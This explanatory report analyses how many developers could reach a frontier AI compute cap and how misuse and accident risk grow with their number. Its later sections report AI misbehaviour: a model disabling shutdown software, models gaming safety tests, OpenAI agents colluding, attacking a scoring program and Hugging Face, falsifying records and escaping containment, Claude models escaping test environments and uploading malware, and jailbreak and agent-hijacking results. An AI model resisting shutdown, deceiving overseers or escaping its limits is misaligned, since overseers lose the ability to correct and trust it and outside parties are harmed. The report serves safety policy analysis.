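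They assume no cap. They also counted the new models each year that come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and found that this number stays almost constant at about 15, because the frontier moves up as fast as the followers do. By contrast, the total number of models above a fixed level of compute grows by more each year. A cap would hold the frontier at a fixed level, so models near it would accumulate.

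Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models had passed these levels by late 2026, because most developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's public list had 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025, with another 22 that might have qualified. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

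Anthropic has disclosed that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that the true number may be towards the lower end. Other developers may have used more, since Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. A low count for this reason would not be reassuring, because it would mean that strong models take less compute to train than outsiders thought. McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June.

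These figures count models, and the number of developers is smaller. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, or almost three models each. If that ratio held, 165 models in 2028 would mean about 60 developers. The real number would probably be lower, because established companies keep adding models. Even 30 developers would be far more than the handful people usually have in mind when they talk about the frontier.

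### The gap between the United States and China

China is the follower that matters most to a treaty. Parrack puts the American lead in research and development at a few months. The cybersecurity comparison also suggests a short lead, since the open model that trailed by six or seven months is Chinese. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare only published models, and companies in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones.

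If the leaders stopped today, Chinese developers would reach the leaders' present level in roughly half a year at their current pace. They might take longer if, as Lifland and colleagues argue, an American slowdown would slow them too. Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in export controls. Under a cap that allowed catch-up, Chinese developers would eventually close that lead too.

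The gap in computing power is much wider. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China. Other estimates are lower. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave shares of 77% and 12%. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, because the American total is spread over several rival companies.

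### Export controls

No treaty limits who may train a frontier model, so American controls on the sale of advanced chips are currently the main limit on spread. In the counting rule, the controls reduce P by keeping chips from actors who have the money for them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the controls, with some reversals, since October 2022.

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a new rule that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls by using chips remotely in third countries. For example, a Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them in a Malaysian data centre. The American law firm Morrison Foerster explains the main changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced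 chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

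The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of full speed, they would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and about a century to perform 10²⁷. The controls could therefore do a lot to keep Chinese companies from reaching a high ceiling, but much less if the ceiling is low. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might also rent a permitted amount at several unconnected sites.

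Smuggling is a bigger leak. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in ten months if one developer had them all.

The controls also do little about copying. The November rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. This removed a special export category for AI model weights. A treaty with open entry would raise another problem, because a state that cannot buy the chips would gain little from the right to train up to the ceiling.

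### Why equal models don't mean equal power

If China's models became as good as those of the United States, the United States could still run more copies, because its chips provide about nine times as much computing power. Parrack concludes that it could put about nine times as many AI workers into its economy and armed forces, including several AI defenders for every attacker China could field.

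The ratio could be even larger. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left for running models and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. More chips also speed up research, because a developer can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to divide into parallel tasks. Under a cap, faster research would still help a leader find better algorithms and get more capability out of the same FLOP.

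RAND makes a similar argument about the economy. With less compute, China has less room to deploy AI widely, try different approaches, support several strong companies and sell AI services abroad. A training cap could strengthen the American position here, because chips that developers can no longer use for larger training runs can run more copies of existing models.

This makes catch-up easier for the leading state to accept but offers less protection against misuse. A country needs millions of copies to automate its economy, while an attacker may need only a few. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each. A state with a ninth of America's compute could pay for many of them, and so could a criminal group with far less.

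## How misuse and accident risk grow with the number of developers

Each additional organisation that holds a ceiling-level model could lose control of it or let someone misuse it. Basic probability gives a first estimate of how fast this risk grows with the number of holders, but it leaves out several factors that matter for a treaty.

### The basic formula

Suppose each holder has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and no holder's luck affects another's. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all N holders do so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

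1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p, the risk from each holder, is 1% (an illustrative figure), the total risk is about 3% with three holders and 26% with thirty. As long as the total risk is small, it is close to N × p for N holders, so ten times as many holders means nearly ten times the risk, whatever p is.

Risk grows with the number of years in the same way as it grows with the number of holders. Three holders over ten years run the same 26% risk as thirty holders over one year, and thirty holders over ten years run a 95% risk. Limiting the number of holders therefore only slows how fast risk accumulates. If a cap is to last for decades, p has to fall as well.

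In *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) applied this formula to laboratories that make bird flu more contagious. American records showed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories over ten years, that gives an 18% chance of at least one escape. With a yearly risk of 2.4%, which they derived from a government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas, the chance is 91%. The government later cut its estimate of the 50-year risk of an escape from the Kansas laboratory from over 70% to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because of how the government had treated dependencies between failures.

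Klotz (2015) shows how much the estimated risk depends on p. With 30 laboratories, the chance of an escape is 45% if p is 0.2%, but only 0.03% if p is one in a million. Klotz took the one-in-a-million figure from another virologist's analysis and, according to Undark, now regards his own earliest estimates, from 2012, as out of date. Experts disagree this much even about laboratories, which have decades of accident records, so any value of p for AI developers deserves little confidence. The formula is more useful for comparing the risk from three holders with the risk from thirty than for predicting a disaster.

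### When developers share the same flaws

Real developers are not independent, because they train on much the same internet text and read the same research, and followers may distil the leaders' models. The same flaw can therefore appear in many developers' models. The table shows how this overlap changes the result when each holder's yearly risk stays at about 1%.

| Source of each holder's 1% risk | At least one failure, 3 holders | At least one failure, 30 holders | All 30 fail in the same year |
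|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes | 3% | 26% | Practically never |
| Half separate, half a shared flaw | 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Entirely a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Flaws shared across models lower the chance of a catastrophe in any given year but raise the chance of a worse one, because the models can fail together. If all thirty do, there may be no working model left to help repair the damage.

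There is some evidence that models from different developers make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

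Wrong exam answers are very different from catastrophes, so we cannot tell from these results how much of p is shared. But the results cast doubt on using one company's model to check another's. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrated them, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

### How one release changes the count

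If one developer publishes its model weights, or a thief steals and publishes them, licensing a thirty-first developer adds little to the risk of misuse.

The number of holders still affects how soon this happens. If each holder has a 5% chance per year of releasing or losing its weights to the public, the average wait for the first release is about seven years with three holders and 15 months with thirty. (The 5% is another invented figure.)

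The misuse risk an extra holder adds therefore depends on how far its model surpasses the best open model. Without a cap, the leaders keep restoring that gap by training stronger models. Under a cap that held capability at a fixed level, openly releasing a single model at that level would close the gap permanently.

### The developer with the weakest safeguards

Someone who wants to misuse a model through a developer's public service can try one developer after another until a request gets through. Protection against this misuse is then only as good as the weakest developer's safeguards. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted this weakest-link case with goods that depend on everyone's combined effort and with "best-shot" goods, which depend only on the greatest single effort. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by Varian, uses the example of a city wall. If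 attackers can choose where to climb, the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point.

If each developer independently has a 90% chance of stopping a particular attacker, the chance that all of them stop the attacker is 73% with three developers but 4% with thirty.

Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members whose costs of effort differ, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high. Adding identical members makes no difference in his model, where reliability depends only on the lowest level of effort. In practice, luck also matters. If safeguards failed independently, as in the calculation above, thirty equally careful developers would still be easier to exploit than three, because an attacker would have more chances to get through. They would also have more accidents, since each runs its own training and experiments.

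Hirshleifer found that people neglect their share of the work less in the weakest-link case than when only the total effort matters, because nobody can rely on others to make up for a lapse. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* supported this. But a developer has this incentive only if it would itself suffer from the disaster, and a careful developer gains little by being much more careful than the least careful one.

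Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows similar reasoning. An earlier version committed the company to keeping its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This conclusion suits a company that wants to keep training, but it is hard to dismiss.

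Varian also finds that making parties pay for whatever damage occurs does not generally produce the right amount of care in a weakest-link system. A better rule sets a standard of care and makes anyone who falls below it liable. This suggests that a treaty covering many developers should set minimum safeguards that all of them must meet.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous model may also spread because a well-meaning holder decides that everyone should have it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this becomes more likely as the number of holders grows. When any one member can act on behalf of the whole group, the most optimistic member determines whether the action is taken.

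In their model, an action such as publishing a model's weights has a true value V to the world, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N holders estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose V is −1, so publication would be a mistake. Each holder will publish if its error is greater than +1, and the probability of that is about 16%. With N holders, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, or about 40% with three holders, 50% with four and over 99% with thirty.

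Nobody in the model is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be too low as too high. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but its highest estimate, which determines what happens, moves further above the truth. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

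The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a training run, so the more pessimistic side decides. This protects against reckless runs but will also stop some harmless ones.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Share information and discuss the decision.** This may resolve the disagreement. Sometimes, however, the information is itself dangerous to share, and people can still disagree after a full discussion.
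- **Allow for the curse when judging alone.** Holders should ask what the action is probably worth if theirs is the highest estimate. When good and bad actions are equally common and as variable as the errors, each of four holders should act only if its estimate exceeds 1. In the example above, that cuts the chance of a mistaken publication from 50% to about 9%. To use this method, a holder has to know roughly how many others could act.
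- **Defer to the group when acting.** Holders can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. With five holders and V at −1, a majority would wrongly approve publication about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one of them would publish if each decided alone.

American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. National laws are not enough for AI models, because the most optimistic government may allow developers to publish weights, which can then cross borders. A treaty that lets many developers train up to the compute cap would therefore also need a common rule on publishing weights.

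*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not an inherent defect of collective action, because rational agents can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that people can do the calculation in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action by citing history, in which lone dissenters often turned out to be right. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably opposed doing so. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might have made history worse, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. Few of the celebrated cases could have caused irreversible global harm, so they are weak evidence for letting each developer decide whether to publish a dangerous model.

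*The Unilateralist's Curse*, in a working version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), raises another objection, that deferring to the group can make an already powerful group more powerful, as when members of a criminal cartel learn to cooperate. If the few licensed developers voted only among themselves, they might protect their own position in the name of caution. A vote that included the people affected would reduce this danger.

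The calculation also assumes that developers' errors are independent. If all the developers relied on the same safety tests, they might make the same mistakes, and their thirty opinions would amount to far fewer independent ones. Commercial motives have the opposite effect, because a developer that expects to profit from publishing may go ahead even if it has judged the danger correctly.

### Why spread is hard to undo

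Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* why governments that admit too many developers cannot easily reverse the decision. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train a frontier model, but it can run the finished model on only a few. Inspectors would therefore have to look for much smaller computer clusters to find illegal copies than to find illegal training.

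A developer that agreed to delete its model would have trouble proving it. Training produces many copies, because the weights sit on many chips and the developer saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records, an insider could have extracted the weights from the hardware. Barnett calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem, and rates the development and release of catastrophically dangerous models as "almost impossible" to reverse. He considers several political obstacles, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, reversible.

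A state that leaves the treaty, or a company that loses its licence, can keep the models it already has. The authorities can take away its large clusters, which would limit how many copies it runs, but they can't be sure that they have removed every copy. This is an argument for admitting new developers gradually, because a government can license more developers later but can't reliably reduce the number that have models by revoking licences.

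Barnett's argument covers models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help build a model that could, or gain either ability through modification. For weaker models, it does little harm that spread is permanent. But he warns that nobody can reliably tell in advance which models will have these abilities, so governments might not learn that a cap was too high until dozens of developers had reached it.

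### The case for adapting to spread

Many people who take misuse seriously still think that restricting access is the wrong main response. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025) agrees that AI could help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or build biological weapons, but argues that the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. A task that takes a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop within a couple of years. She argues that if making a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

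Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would then take 10²⁴ FLOP after about 20 months at the fastest rate, or a little over six years at the slowest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. The supply of chips is a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but not for copying one.

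Toner calls the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, and she would use it to prepare for attacks. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, use the best models to build defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. She supports keeping new models private for a while because that lengthens the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case, arguing that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply and also blocks beneficial uses.

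Adaptation can offset an increase in the number of holders. If better defences stopped nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and attacks were the only danger, each holder's annual risk, p, would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The total risk from thirty holders would then be about 3% a year, the same as from three holders without the better defences.

Wider access to frontier AI could strengthen defence. Many organisations look for flaws in their own software or watch for unusual diseases, and each can protect people whom a distant AI company would never think about. Defence may therefore resemble a total-effort good, where protection depends on everyone's combined effort. Varian finds that such goods become more reliable as more people contribute. Defence can also be a best-shot good, where protection depends on the single best effort. For example, one laboratory's vaccine can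 protect everyone, and having more developers raises the chance that one of them will find it.

A hospital can defend itself using a model that someone else runs, and three developers could sell that access to every hospital in the world. Defensive tools can therefore spread without the weights spreading, unless the few developers that hold the weights refuse to serve some countries or those countries have good reason not to depend on them. States outside the leading group may well have such reasons, so the case for more developers is stronger internationally than within one country.

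Toner's argument is weaker against limiting the number of developers at the ceiling than against trying to keep a capability from terrorists forever. She thinks chip controls could realistically reduce the number of actors able to build the largest clusters. But she assumes the frontier keeps moving. If a cap stopped the leaders at a fixed capability, each year's better algorithms would let smaller clusters reach it, and the limit on developers would become harder to enforce. A treaty could delay this by restricting research, as the MIRI draft does.

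Such a cap would also help adaptation by giving defenders time to prepare for one generation of models before the next arrives. Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly, and she does not propose it as a solution to models escaping human control. Against that danger, better locks and vaccines may be of little use, and the number of developers matters even if defenders have excellent tools.

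### What evidence would decide

For misuse, the most useful comparison is between the length of the buffer and the time defenders need. In cybersecurity, where the best open model trails the frontier by six or seven months, adaptation is working if most hospitals and power companies need no longer than that to repair the flaws a new model finds. If they need years, limits on spread are more valuable, even if they only delay it. Each threat has to be assessed separately, because a software company can distribute a repair in days, while a new vaccine also needs trials and factories.

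Costs matter as much as speed. In Varian's model of a contest between an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make the greatest possible effort and still faces attacks. Researchers could compare the cost of GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox with the cost of finding and fixing the same flaws first. They could also measure whether wider access to models lowers the defender's cost faster than the attacker's.

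A limit on the number of developers is also worthwhile only if it keeps models contained long enough to outweigh its drawbacks. If thieves regularly obtain closed models within months, excluding latecomers mainly damages goodwill. Security good enough to make leaks rare would strengthen the case for a limit.

Accidents are harder to learn from, because nobody can wait for enough catastrophes to estimate p, the yearly risk per developer. With 12 developers and a yearly risk of 1% each, the first catastrophe would take more than eight years on average. Governments would have to count near misses instead, such as models that escape their test environments or safeguards that fail without serious harm. They could also record whether the same fault appears at several companies. If it usually does, the thirtieth developer adds less to the chance of an accident than the basic formula implies. The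 formula is nearly correct if most faults are specific to one company.

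## Uneven safety practice and regulatory capacity among late entrants

The calculations so far gave every developer the same yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. Many people expect late entrants to be more dangerous than the leaders, because they have less experience and less money for safety, or because weaker governments oversee them. Suppose three established developers each carry a yearly risk of 1% and 27 late entrants each carry 3%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then

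1 − 0.99³ × 0.97²⁷ ≈ 57%,

compared with 26% if all thirty were at 1%. The percentages are invented, and the formula still treats the developers' failures as independent. In this example, nearly all the danger comes from the late entrants. If the three leaders became perfectly safe, the total would fall only to 56%.

The risk a developer poses depends partly on how it tests its models, guards the weights, blocks misuse and reports accidents. It also depends on how much its government can make it do, which requires laws, expert staff and enough independence from the companies to act against them. A strong regulator can force a careless company to improve, and without a regulator, a careful company may become careless when it changes owners or runs short of money.

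### Scores for nine developers

The broadest comparison of developers' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The table shows the overall result and three of the six domains.

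| Developer | Country | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D− | D | F |
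| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three leading developers are clearly ahead, which supports the common expectation. Nationality is a poorer guide, since the three failing companies come from three different regions. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta in the last column, which relies most on results such as safety benchmark scores. They did worst in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests.

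Some of the gap may reflect secrecy. The institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that companies disclose too little for it to judge how well they protect their weights. Four of the five lowest-scoring companies did not answer its survey, and answering was one of the indicators. Another was whether a company had endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is more a political position than a safety practice. To reduce national bias, the institute gave its seven reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of them was Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing.

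The companies split more clearly by country on whether they have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies in the index have published one, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral have not. But the reviewers found that the American frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release. xAI had no procedure connecting a failed test to the decision to deploy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

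Law also explains part of the pattern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses California's statute and the EU AI Act to define which models it covers. Such a document is useful evidence that a company is complying with a disclosure rule, but a company could write one without changing how it trains its models.

### Tests of Chinese models

Direct tests of models do not depend on what developers disclose. In September 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on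 leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

CAISI is not neutral, because the Trump administration had asked it to evaluate "adversary" AI as part of a plan to keep the United States ahead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Selective testing probably does not explain a gap between 94% and 8%, but the models CAISI tested are now more than a year old.

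In July 2026, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. In a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. However, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

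The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the exercise did not test those safeguards. It still shows that a follower can matter for misuse before it catches up, because a model that can complete half of an attack may be more useful to a criminal than a more capable model that refuses to attempt it.

Chinese researchers have found problems too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model from October by Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that took no money or special access from the company. The model did better than earlier versions on blackmail and on access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. This criticism comes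 from inside China, so American rivalry cannot explain it, and the improvement over earlier versions suggests that DeepSeek had not simply ignored safety.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the American level within a few months. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can get a good score from any tester, so behavioural tests are becoming less reliable as followers catch up.

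Comparisons also depend on how a developer releases its models. A company usually runs separate filters on a closed model, while anyone can run an open one without them. *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis' index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests, tests each kind as an attacker would find it, with closed models accessed through the developer's own service and open ones run locally without filters. This method measures public exposure well, but it can give a careful developer a low score for publishing its weights. The index also has industry partners that develop models themselves, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

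### What governments can require

Several governments now have laws that apply to frontier developers, but most of these laws regulate disclosure and risk management and let companies decide whether to train a model.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
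| California SB 53 | Makers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
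| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China | Control content; some services must also pass a security assessment and register | August 2023 |

These laws fit incumbents better than late entrants. SB 53 deliberately leaves smaller companies alone, as the AI website TensorFeed notes. A new developer with rich backers and few customers could train a model at the cap and still have revenue below $500 million. Most of this year's Claude models also fall below California's compute threshold. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, no new model could lawfully cross either California's threshold or the EU's, although the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. A treaty that relied on national law would need thresholds well below its own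 cap.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation of New York's law is at most $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter. Bad publicity or losing a market may deter a large company more than the fine.

A government can also have great power over developers without a specialist law. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the department used an export-control directive and cited national security. Such an order is a poor model for a treaty, because other states could not easily tell whether it was about safety or trade.

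China's government can also act quickly. In 2020 it halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. But its regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials often have their own reasons to protect a successful company. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province that had attracted an AI company might protect it in the same way. The generative AI measures also do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, even if the training run is dangerous.

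Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the world's best testers, but the government founded it without legal power to block a model. The EU has one of the strictest laws, yet it is home to Mistral, the lowest-scoring company in the index. A good law does not quickly make developers careful, so a company's low score does not prove that its government is a weak regulator.

The largest gap in oversight may open in states that acquire computing power before they have regulators able to oversee its use. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are planning some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China, and Malaysia already hosts many. Their ministries can approve a data centre and its power supply, but judging whether a model running there can evade its monitors takes specialists who are scarce even in London and San Francisco. Regulatory independence is also a problem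 where the state owns the developer. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund, for example, owns Humain, the country's main AI company, so a Saudi regulator that stopped a training run would be acting against its own government's investment.

### Moving to the laxest jurisdiction

Shipping shows how uneven regulation could get worse. A Greek shipowner can register a vessel in Liberia or Panama without sending it there. The country of registration, called the flag state, collects a fee and is mainly responsible for enforcing safety standards on board. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. Some registries open to foreign owners are strict, but a state that wants more business can offer lower costs and fewer inspections, and owners who dislike inspections have a reason to choose it.

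An AI developer could similarly register its company in one state, rent chips in another and employ its researchers in a third. Each government could then claim that another was responsible. Data centres take years to build and need a great deal of power, so the hardware is slow to move, but a developer can rent chips abroad without moving its staff. States that compete for data centres might offer light supervision along with cheap electricity and tax relief.

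The idea that developers will move to avoid regulation is still mostly a prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed in San Francisco despite California's SB 53, probably because staff, investors and chips matter more to them than the burden of publishing a safety framework. A strict treaty would give developers a much stronger reason to leave.

Shipping also offers a partial solution. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. European governments responded by coordinating inspections in their own ports, where they can now detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies. The EU AI Act similarly applies to any company that offers a model on the European market. It gives the EU little influence over a military project or a developer that keeps its model for internal use. Chip suppliers have wider influence because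 every large training run needs their products. They could refuse to supply a data centre whose host state does not enforce the agreed standards.

### Whether incumbents are safer

The most serious accidents on record this year happened at the leading companies. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but a shared server for software packages let them see each other's activity. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began using the server as a message board.

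*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and one agent came to direct hundreds of others. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how that program worked. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

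Two of the investigators work for the evaluation group METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

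In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks, and it introduced new rules. Automated monitors must raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and staff must stop the run if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). On 20 September, an agent escaped containment again. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to contact a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, meeting the new standard, and human reviewers received it three minutes later (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI paused training a second time because its earlier improvements had proved insufficient (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). By late October, it had notified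 more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Parrack.

When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests, it found three in which Claude models had escaped badly isolated test environments. 北京商报 reports that the models reached real servers and that one uploaded malware to a public library of Python software. Two of the affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes a similar escape by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, along with breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

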